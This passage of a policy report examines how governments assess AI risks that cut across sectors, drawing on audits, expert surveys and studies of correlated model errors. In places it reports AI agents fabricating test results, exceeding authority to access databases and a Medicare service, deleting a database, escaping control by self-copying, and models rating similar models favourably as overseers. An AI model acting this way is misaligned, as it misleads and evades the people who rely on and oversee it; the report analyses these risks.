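Laws and published plans show what a government has committed to, but not how well its departments do the work. Auditors and public inquiries can judge this better because they read unpublished documents and question the officials who wrote them. US auditors have examined agencies' assessments of AI risk directly. The most relevant British reviews are about pandemics and space weather, which, like AI, affect many sectors at once.

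### The US audit of AI risk assessments

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors. By the January 2024 deadline, nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector.

The US Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits federal programmes for Congress, read all 17 risk assessments for its report *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. It drew six steps from federal guidance that a sound assessment should include, and none of the 17 fully completed all six.

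| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | Some details, such as sources, in two |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify the risks | 0 | Likelihood, in all but one |
| Measure the level of each risk | 0 | A measure of both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 | The whole step, in one |
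| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | The whole step in ten, and part of it in seven |

The missing likelihoods matter most, because nobody can rank risks properly without them. Suppose one AI fault would cost a sector $10 million every two years, and another would cost it $1 billion once in a thousand years. The first costs an average of $5 million a year and the second $1 million, but an assessment that recorded only the damage from each occurrence would rank the second far higher. The auditors thought the lack of such measurements was one reason agencies had not matched precautions to risks.

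The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. But most had also followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security that left out likelihoods. This weakness therefore began with the department, and more expertise in each sector would probably not have fixed it.

A probability based on almost no data can give false confidence, which is a reason to leave likelihoods out. But experts' estimates, like the Swiss ones for solar storms, at least let officials compare one hazard with another.

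The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, then compared the sectors' assessments, as officials did in Switzerland. The department reported more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and sorted them into ten categories, such as forecasting and automated customer service. The categories describe the work AI does but not whose model does it, so they would not by themselves show that two sectors relied on the same model.

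The agency had also given the sectors three categories of risk to consider: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI's design and implementation. A faulty shared model would fit the third category, but the sudden withdrawal of a model that worked well would not easily fit any of them.

An agency could complete all six of the auditors' steps for its own sector without asking who else used the same supplier. The audit is strong evidence that the assessments were incomplete, because the auditors read every one. It is much weaker evidence about whether complete assessments would have found a hazard that spans sectors. The auditors withheld which sectors had which weaknesses because the information might be sensitive.

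The auditors' only recommendation was that the department quickly correct its guidance and share it with every lead agency. The department agreed. It had already issued a better template in August 2024, which covered cross-sector risks but still did not fully address likelihood, and it planned to finish the remaining guidance by 31 March 2025.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. In March he signed another order, which led the department to pause related work on infrastructure protection during a wider review. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office still listed its recommendation as open, and the department expected to implement it by 31 March 2027, two years later than planned and more than three years after the agencies submitted their first assessments. Those assessments describe how industries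 used AI in early 2024, so they are probably of little use for planning now.

A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general. The specific duty to assess AI came from an executive order, so the next president could revoke it without Congress's approval.

### A pandemic with an owner and the wrong scenario

In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, a member recalled that before Covid-19, British officials had estimated that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people (Hansard, 2023). By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died. The member also recalled that Roger Hargreaves, director of the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, had said other governments regarded the British risk assessment as a gold standard.

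The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found "fatal strategic flaws" in how the country had assessed and planned for risks (quoted by the MP Jim Shannon in the Commons in June 2026; Hansard, 2026). It concluded that the lead-department model does not suit emergencies that affect every part of the state, and recommended that the Cabinet Office lead preparations for them instead.

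A health department understands disease, but other ministries run schools, borders and support for people who can't work. The lead department can ask them to prepare but cannot order them to.

The pandemic planning had two faults that need different remedies. Officials had prepared for influenza, and nobody had made sure that every ministry had a workable plan for its own part. A stronger Cabinet Office could demand the missing plans. But the Cabinet Office already ran the national risk assessment that had produced the low estimate for coronaviruses, so correcting the influenza scenario also required people with the knowledge and independence to challenge it.

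### Shared ownership of catastrophic risks

In July 2025, the UK Government said that ministers had chosen to share ownership of catastrophic risks between the lead departments and the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office and the lead department jointly chair some of the boards that oversee these risks. The Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out when it would take over the response. The boards can take unresolved problems to the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers that the prime minister created in July 2024.

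The Inquiry had also called for an independent body, established by law, to scrutinise preparations. Ministers agreed that officials needed more outside challenge to avoid groupthink but refused to create the body. Instead, they planned for the UK Resilience Academy, a government training organisation, to convene expert panels from April 2026. Each panel, led by a chair from outside government, reads plans, interviews officials and makes recommendations, which the government has promised to publish unless they are secret.

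These panels could catch a flawed scenario, but the Cabinet Office tells the academy to convene them, which gives the Cabinet Office some control over the scrutiny of its own planning. The panels are also meant to examine the whole-system risks in the classified assessment one at a time, so a failure of a widely used AI model would get a panel only if officials had already included it in that assessment.

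Co-ownership has the same limit, and it does not appear to cover AI as long as the register lists AI as a chronic risk. The new entry for digital failure could qualify for co-ownership, although its published impact score is one level below the highest.

A smaller project, which the Cabinet Office has been working on with the Royal Academy of Engineering, may suit AI better. It is a trial of another way to assess risk, in which officials consider how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. Hospital managers can find out whether their staff could work for a week without a particular model, even if nobody can estimate how likely such a week is.

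The government has been slow to deliver some of its changes. It promised to publish its expectations of lead departments by the end of 2025, but the Cabinet Office published them on 26 November 2026. The 79-page document gives departments a common basis for judging their own performance, so its effect will depend partly on how strictly they judge themselves.

### What auditors found about space weather

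Eruptions on the sun can disturb radio signals, satellites and electricity grids on Earth. Severe space weather has been on the British risk register since 2011. It could disrupt air travel for several weeks, cause local power cuts and interrupt the satellite timing signals that many sectors use.

Severe space weather is a good test of the lead-department model for a cross-cutting hazard. The risk has a scenario, a score and a respected forecaster, the Met Office. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined the preparations in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (March 2026). It praised the forecasting and noted that officials had begun to collect departments' response plans and test them in exercises.

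But they also found that officials at the centre of government did not fully know which sectors had a plan written for space weather and which would use a general one. A general plan for a power cut may work well if a solar storm only cuts the power, but it could fail if the storm also disrupts satellite timing and the plan assumes that other systems will keep working.

The auditors judged that responsibilities for the risk remained unclear, and that the government had not decided how much damage it was willing to accept. Without that decision, nobody can say when preparations are good enough. After the risk had spent 15 years on the register, the split between the Met Office, which makes the forecasts, and the departments that protect the grid, aircraft and satellites was still unclear in practice, though it looks clear on paper.

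The auditors hoped the science department, which had taken over coordination of the risk, would give the work new energy, but ministers abolished the department four months later.

The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, published on 18 November 2026, covers all kinds of risk in central government, from fraud to pandemics. The auditors found that departments had mostly improved their tools and procedures, but still varied significantly in how well they managed risks that cut across organisational boundaries and in how they responded to new threats. This finding is less specific than the one on space weather, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond one badly managed risk.

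### The government's defence of lead departments

On 16 July 2026 Angela Eagle, who had been security minister for about a month, defended the model before the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, alongside Hargreaves, who was still director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The uncorrected transcript contains the government's fullest recent case for keeping departments in charge (National Resilience Committee, 2026).

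Eagle repeated the argument that departments have the expertise and the contacts, and said a separate national agency would have to prepare for everything without that expertise. When Lord Oates asked her about a fire chief's proposal for a lead resilience agency, she replied that the Cabinet Office already coordinated the work and that she "would not get too hung up on structures". Hargreaves said officials would treat resilience as somebody else's task if the government ran it separately from their ordinary work. He cited co-ownership as proof that the government was willing to adjust the system.

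Eagle's best evidence came from her previous job at the environment department. After war in the Middle East disrupted shipping, she met farming suppliers, who told her which fertilisers and chemicals they might run short of, and she passed this on to a central committee. Officials in several sectors did the same, and they found weak points that few people had thought about, including the supply of carbon dioxide, which the food industry uses in manufacturing and to slaughter animals. A central agency without those contacts might have taken longer to find these weak points. But the officials were responding to a disruption that had already happened.

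Hargreaves described a tool that could find such weak points earlier, a map of critical infrastructure called the CNI Knowledge Base. It records where assets are, who owns them and what they depend on. He did not say whether the map includes AI suppliers, but if it did, officials could see which hospitals, banks and power companies would lose the same service in an outage.

The committee's questions about AI, and the answers it received, were about cyber attacks and disinformation. Nobody discussed the risk of an accident with a model that many sectors use.

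In its report of 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee described the government as apparently complacent, although Eagle had insisted that it was not. Members counted dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of which were not connected to one another.

The committee wants a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer at the most senior civil service rank. UK Parliament's summary of the report, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), also lists a single national strategy, wider cyber security regulation and regular stress tests across sectors among the key recommendations. They do not include a separate agency of the kind Eagle rejected.

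A minister with no other duties would have a clear reason to ask about hazards that nobody is responsible for. Eagle objected that threats overlap, so a minister who also deals with crime and terrorism can see more of them. For AI, the stress tests would probably be more useful than the new post. If several sectors had to practise working without the same supplier on the same day, they would quickly learn whether their backup plans relied on one another. Officials would not need to know in advance which department should lead.

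### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pandemics and space weather each had an owner and a place on the register for years while the preparations remained poor. If a shared-model failure were added to the register, somebody would still have to collect the sectors' plans, check that they worked together and test them.

Officials could also plan for the wrong kind of AI failure, as they planned for the wrong kind of pandemic, because their published examples are mostly attacks. Defences against attackers would do little if a developer released a faulty update by mistake, although some measures, such as keeping a manual alternative, would help in both cases.

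Eagle's argument about expertise is less convincing for AI. The energy department knows how power cuts happen and how the electricity industry works. A health department knows what hospitals do with an AI model, but the company that developed it knows far more about why it might fail. Sector experts are still the right people to plan for the effects, but that doesn't mean they should also study the cause.

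Governments could divide AI risk the way they divide space weather, with one specialist body studying the cause and departments preparing for the effects. The AI Security Institute could be that body, since it already tests advanced models, but it would also need information on which organisations use each model. The space weather audit suggests that even this arrangement needs someone at the centre of government to check the departments' plans.

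Scientists can roughly estimate the likelihood of pandemics and solar storms from past events, but there is less history to draw on for general-purpose models, which have been in wide use for only a few years. Developers also replace these models so often that a scenario could be out of date before the next register is published. The government now updates its assessment more often than it used to, which should help a little.

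In other respects, the comparison with a pandemic may make AI look worse than it is. A developer that discovers a bad update can often restore the previous version, and some customers can change supplier, whereas nobody can undo the emergence of a new virus. An AI failure might therefore last hours or days, while a pandemic lasts years. The failure could last longer if the developer has gone out of business or if nobody has noticed that the answers are wrong.

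Governments also have more influence over the cause. They can't prevent a solar storm, but they could require companies that run essential services to keep a second supplier, or require developers to give notice before withdrawing a model. A lead department may not have the legal powers to impose such requirements.

Hargreaves told the committee that officials were examining a closely related question in their review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the 2004 law on emergencies. They are considering whether the government needs powers to step in when businesses make decisions that are sensible for them but contribute to an emergency for everyone else. Choosing the most popular AI model could be such a decision, because it may be the best choice for each hospital or bank even though they would all fail together if the model did. Officials are also looking for critical infrastructure that no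 regulator covers, and the government expects to publish the review in 2027.

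## Surveys of experts on AI risks that no regulator owns

Auditors mostly review assessments that officials have already made. When no department has assessed a hazard, researchers can instead ask experts how likely it is and how much harm it would do. An Australian charity did this with 64 experts in 2025, using Britain's method for assessing national risks. Later that year, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries.

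### The Australian stress test

Greg Sadler and colleagues at the charity Good Ancestors published the AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey of experts, in August 2025. They offered it as a response to the Productivity Commission's call for a review of gaps in existing law. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI companies, according to Australians for AI Safety's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Their fields included AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law.

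Sadler's team asked about five threats that cut across industries. Two involve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

- **Unreliable agents** fail at the task they were given. For example, an agent reports the results of security tests it never ran.
- **Unauthorised agent actions** occur when a capable agent exceeds its authority, such as by breaking into a confidential database while doing market research.
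- **Open-weight misuse** means that people download a published model and remove its safeguards.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities** means that a model helps people carry out cyber attacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control** means that an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying itself or improving its own abilities.

The experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. Moderate harm starts at nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, "high impact" starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The table shows the share of experts who gave each answer, as reported in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government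 consultation on cyber security. The submission gives no separate figure for catastrophic harm from unreliable agents.

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least a 55% chance of moderate or greater harm | High impact | Catastrophic impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 78% | 71% | 48% | – |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
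| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

In The Strategist, Sadler's team put the chance of harm from access to dangerous capabilities at 40% to 50%, and the chance from loss of control at 10% to 20%. They said the experts' top priority was dangerous capabilities, with expected harm of 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion a year.

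The experts disagreed more than these summary figures show. Nearly a fifth thought harm from loss of control more likely than not, although the typical estimate was no higher than 20%. Over half expected a catastrophe if such harm occurred, while about a quarter did not even expect a high impact, so they were probably imagining different events.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. A survey that asked about each degree separately would show whether the experts disagreed about the danger or only about the definition of loss of control.

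### The comparison with the UK register

Australia has no national risk assessment, so Sadler's team used Britain's as a benchmark. They judged loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and ranked all five threats above some traditional security risks, such as terrorist attacks on public transport.

On the British scale, a 10% to 20% chance scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood, and more than 1,000 deaths would be a very serious impact. British assessors score likelihood and impact for the same scenario, but the two numbers in the Australian survey describe different amounts of harm. The likelihood is the chance of at least moderate harm, which starts at nine deaths, while the typical impact rating for loss of control was catastrophic.

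An expert could believe there was a 15% chance of at least nine deaths and a 3% chance of more than 1,000. The British method would give the larger event a likelihood score of 3. Combining the 15% chance with the toll of more than 1,000 deaths would make the threat look worse than the expert believes it is.

British assessors estimate the likelihood of attacks over two years, but the survey used five years for every threat, including weapons and cyber attacks. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 40% to 50% chance over five years would be roughly an 18% to 24% chance over two. That would lower the likelihood score for dangerous capabilities from 5 to 4.

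Sadler's team also expressed the harm from dangerous capabilities as a yearly total. A$20 million a year is a low threshold for a whole country, and thousands of small mistakes by unreliable agents could add up to it without causing an emergency. The British government would probably treat such harm as a chronic risk and leave it unscored.

The survey is a reasonable basis for assessing loss of control as an acute risk, though it doesn't establish that loss of control is as dangerous as a pandemic. The British register has a likelihood band for scenarios with less than a 0.2% chance, so even an estimate far lower than the survey's would not by itself justify leaving loss of control out.

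### Inadequate measures and missing owners

Sadler said in the press release that the experts had found "no one is in charge" of the risks of general-purpose AI. But the published ratings are about whether government measures are adequate, not whether anyone is responsible for the risks. A government can assign responsibility for a risk and still prepare for it inadequately, as Britain did with pandemics.

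Most of the evidence that some AI risks have no responsible regulator comes from Good Ancestors' argument that industry regulators' powers do not cover general-purpose models. Good Ancestors also pointed out that no regulation required anyone to check models for dangerous information before release.

Misuse of open-weight models is the clearest example of a threat beyond a sector regulator's usual powers. Good Ancestors cite an experiment in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests with their safeguards in place, and about 95% after researchers removed them. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can recall it the way a regulator can make a manufacturer recall a faulty heart monitor.

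The ratings are more than a year old, and Australian policy has changed since. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* in November 2026 that the government planned to create an AI safety regulator. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, strengthen their security and report incidents to officials. The government was responding to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service for Medicare statistics. The incident resembles the survey's description of an unauthorised agent action, though it would count as moderate harm only if it cost at least A$20 million or killed nine people. If Parliament passes the plan, one public body would have a duty to look at advanced models and some power over their developers.

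### The MIT panel

The larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and can then change their answers. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The panellists rated 24 AI risks, but for most questions they rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

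For each risk, a panellist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A panellist might put 30 points on "minor", 50 on "substantial" and 20 on "severe". The spread shows how uncertain each person is, which a single score would not show. The panellists did the exercise twice, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective ones.

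The panel put the chance of a catastrophe without new precautions at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5%, which fell to 12% with precautions. The panel also rated governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI, as a separate risk, with about a 14% chance of catastrophe.

The experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors, and hotels and restaurants to be among the least. They rated finance as highly vulnerable to fraud, AI system failures and attacks on AI systems, and health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hung and colleagues used these sector ratings in their study of US documents.

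The panel also rated who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it, judging responsibility by a body's obligation to act, ability to act and part in causing the harm. The experts rated AI users and the public as the most exposed, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies.

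The finding about developers is evidence against a purely sector-led design. One panellist compared developers to social media platforms, arguing that although users share the false posts, the platforms are the best place to intervene.

The finding about governments is less helpful for deciding who should own a risk, because it groups all public bodies together. A finance ministry, a medicines regulator and an AI safety institute could each assume that another was responsible, and the panel's answers would look the same. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the danger that when many bodies share responsibility, none of them will take it.

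### Who chose the experts

Good Ancestors had taken a position on AI before it ran the survey. It told a state parliamentary inquiry that it was a charity dedicated to reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future (Good Ancestors Policy, 2023). Before the 2025 federal election, it coordinated a campaign for an Australian AI Act and a safety institute, according to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. A few months later, the stress test concluded that an AI Act was the best way to make developers assess their models.

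This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, and public health charities also commission surveys on disease. But people already worried about advanced AI were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Of the experts surveyed, 93% considered measures against loss of control inadequate. A random sample of AI researchers or civil servants might have been less critical.

The MIT team disclosed more about how it recruited its panel. It invited 826 people, drawn from its own database and panellists' recommendations, and 163 completed the survey. The other panellists came through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. About 79% were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other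 experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about the risks they study.

Saeri contributed to the Australian study and Sadler co-authored the MIT paper, so agreement between the two surveys is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the MIT study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues report that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

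### Anchoring and group pressure

Anchoring is the tendency to start an estimate from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. In a survey about unfamiliar events, the answer scale can be the anchor. Someone who has no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is may put some points on each of the five levels because the form lists them.

The MIT panel counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than US$100 billion in losses, or did equivalent damage to things such as democracy. This equates a million deaths with US$100 billion, or US$100,000 per death, a small fraction of the value governments use when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. US$100 billion is also less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so a harm rated catastrophic could be a costly but survivable economic loss. The team had raised the financial threshold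 from US$10 billion because some AI risks already do that much damage each year.

The experts' estimates may have depended more on the type of risk than on the amount of harm specified. The MIT panel gave AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe worldwide. The Australians gave loss of control a 10% to 20% chance of causing at least nine deaths or A$20 million in costs in Australia. These estimates are similar even though the amounts of harm are very different. The surveys also used different risk categories and different experts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

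The effect of group pressure is harder to judge. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the others by reputation, and written reasons can correct misunderstandings. But a panellist who sees a chart of everyone's answers may move towards the middle without learning anything new. The MIT team filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds, though, which probably encouraged people to keep them. About a fifth of the panel did not complete all three rounds. If dissenters were more likely to leave, the remaining experts would agree more than the original group did.

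The MIT team counted the panel as agreeing on a vulnerability or responsibility rating only when more than 60% of the experts chose the same score and at least 90% were within one point of it. When the panel rated how vulnerable different groups were, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this test, but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings did. The data are public, so other researchers could check how far answers moved between rounds.

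### Estimates for events without a precedent

Experts can use past events to estimate some of these risks. Cybercrime leaves records of attacks and losses, and in July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's database without permission. No AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control, so estimates of that risk depend on arguments about how future systems will behave.

Experts have an uneven record on such questions. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a proven record of accurate forecasting did. They say the estimates from their own panel broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. A tenfold error would move a risk by one or two places on the British likelihood scale, so the estimates are too rough to rank the risks precisely.

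The panel's estimates also look high when taken together. If the 18 risks with a chance of at least 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against this calculation because the risks are probably linked and the panel was not asked about the total. But if 85% is implausible, either the risks overlap heavily or some of the separate estimates are too high.

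Official risk registers depend on expert judgement too, for example in the Swiss scores for solar storms and the British scenarios for attacks that have never happened. Governments can also underestimate risks, as Britain did with deaths from a coronavirus pandemic. It would be inconsistent for a government to reject estimates of AI risk only because they are opinions.

The main advantage of an official assessment is that its experts score a written scenario with a stated cause, duration and consequences. Reviewers can then argue about particular steps, such as how long a hospital could manage without power. The MIT category of weapons and cyber attacks, by contrast, covers cases from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing an ordinary chatbot. A department also remains responsible for its estimate after publishing it, and can revise it using new evidence.

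A government could start with the survey results and have its own panel write and score a few scenarios. The panel should include sceptics and people with good forecasting records as well as AI safety specialists.

### Hazards the experts did not rate

The Australian study's five threats do not include correlated failure or provider dependence. All five involve a model doing something wrong or a person misusing it. None of them would cover a developer going bankrupt and withdrawing a model that worked well.

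Unreliable agents are the threat closest to correlated failure, because an agent that fabricates test results in one company may do so in every company that uses it. But the definition describes a single agent failing its user, so an expert who rated the threat highly could have been imagining either thousands of unrelated mistakes or one fault in a shared model. The 78% who called current measures inadequate for this threat therefore provide no evidence about whether regulators have overlooked shared failures.

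The MIT panel rated each sector's vulnerability separately and did not estimate the chance that finance and health care would fail on the same day. Its entry on concentrated power is mainly about inequality and control.

The panel rated providers of computing, cloud services and data among the groups least vulnerable to AI risks, and gave them comparatively little responsibility. The vulnerability rating does not measure how much a hospital or bank would suffer if one of these providers stopped working, which is the concern with provider dependence.

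Overreliance on AI, another related risk, ranked 20th of the 24 for severity, but eighth when all the panellists chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about harms that the severity scale does not capture well, or that some risks outside their own field come to mind more easily.

A survey on dependence would need a definite event, such as a week without a particular model, and a different mix of experts. AI specialists can estimate how such a failure might start, but hospital managers and bank operations staff can better judge how long their organisations could keep working without the model.

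## Experiments and theory on AI models that fail together

Risk assessments and expert surveys mostly deal with one sector at a time. Even correct estimates for every sector would not be enough to calculate how likely several sectors are to fail together, because that depends on how much of the risk comes from shared causes. Reliability engineers have a simple method for this problem. Researchers have studied the AI version of the problem through theory and tests on hundreds of models.

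### Ten sectors and one shared cause

Suppose ten sectors, such as banking, hospitals and telecoms, each estimate a 5% chance of a serious AI failure within five years. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more sectors have such a failure in that time is about 0.006%, or one in 16,000.

Now suppose that 30% of each sector's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a fault in a model they all use. The 30% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. The chance that five or more sectors fail rises more than 200-fold, to about 1.5%. This moves the joint failure from likelihood band 1 to band 3 on the British scale, although every sector still reports a risk of about 5%.

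This calculation uses the beta-factor model, which engineers apply to machines with backup parts. A power station may have two cooling pumps so that it can survive the loss of one, but a flood could stop both. Such events matter because they can defeat the purpose of having a backup, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, and the nuclear industry led the work on them. The formula for *k* or more failures among *n* sectors is:

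P(*k* or more fail) ≈ βp + (1 − βp) × B

Here p is each sector's chance of failure (0.05), and β is the share of that risk that comes from the common cause (0.3). B is the chance that *k* or more sectors fail for separate reasons, given that each has a (1 − β)p = 3.5% chance of doing so. The first term, βp, is 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. B is about 0.001%, so nearly all the risk of *k* or more sectors failing together comes from the common cause.

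If the shared part made up just over 4% of each sector's risk, the joint failure would leave band 1, and at 20% it would reach band 3.

The model assumes that every component fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual. Real faults rarely hit every component. Suppose instead that the shared fault happened twice as often but had only a 50% chance of hitting each sector. The shared part of each sector's risk would still be 30%, and the chance of five or more failures would be about 2%, so the assumption doesn't explain the result.

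A shared cause can also make a country look safer. In the example, it lowers the chance that at least one sector fails within five years from about 40% to about 31%, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. The average number of failures stays the same. But sectors usually help each other recover, so ten failures at once are likely to do more damage than ten spread over decades. One of Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk is harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses.

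### Why a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Many organisations can also lose by relying on the same algorithm, even when it works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple hiring market in which two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a software company. The software is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas their staff make independent mistakes. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

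For some levels of accuracy, each firm does best to use the software whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if both relied on their staff. The proof turns on two conditions:

- **Independent rankings are valuable.** If both firms use the software, the one that hires second gets the software's second choice. With a separate, equally accurate ranking, it could take its own first choice whenever the two rankings disagreed, and on average that person would be better.
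- **A weaker rival is better to have.** A firm that hires second finds stronger candidates left over if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If the software has a certain level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the software or with its own staff. A firm using staff would do better if its rival also went back to staff, so both firms would be better off if both used staff than if both used the software. But neither will keep using staff, because a firm whose rival uses staff gains by switching to the software. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

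A regulator who inspected either firm alone would find that it had bought the better tool. The harm is visible only when looking at both firms, and it can occur without a fault or an attack.

The result does not apply to every use of shared software. If the software is accurate enough, both firms gain, because a nearly perfect ranking gives them the best two candidates. The firms are also competing for the same people, whereas two hospitals that use the same program to summarise notes take nothing from each other. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

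### People rejected everywhere

A shared algorithm can also harm particular people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the risk that one applicant gets the same bad result from every organisation. They measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, one applicant in eight should be rejected by all three. If one in four actually is, the score is 2.

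In experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The results for products built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Products were more alike when developers kept the shared model fixed and trained only a small final part than when they adjusted the whole model. The models were small by today's standards. Still, the finding suggests that a list of which organisations use which model would be a useful start for officials, but they could not work out from it alone which organisations would fail together.

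Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though different algorithms would exclude different people. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm. They accept that a variety of algorithms provides more information, because different systems detect different things, although one program that combined them all could do as well if anyone managed to build it.

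This is a good argument about jobs, school places and anything else in fixed supply, but it does not apply to mistakes that benefit nobody. If every hospital's software overlooks the same dangerous drug combination, no other patient is better off.

Switching to different models may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers used a mixture of the models, around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. When each simulated employer had one job to fill, applicants who found work did best if every employer used the same model, because the most popular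 candidates had several offers to choose from.

### How researchers count shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the models picked the same wrong answer.

On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

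Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A hospital that had chosen these two as its main model and its backup would have had almost no protection against wrong answers, and could not have known this from the product names.

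Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers right and wrong answers together:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is about 65%. A similarity score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. If these two actually agree on 75% of the questions, their score is about 0.28. The full version of the score also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

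Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

This also weakens the common safeguard of having one AI model check another's work. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

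### The objection that some questions are hard

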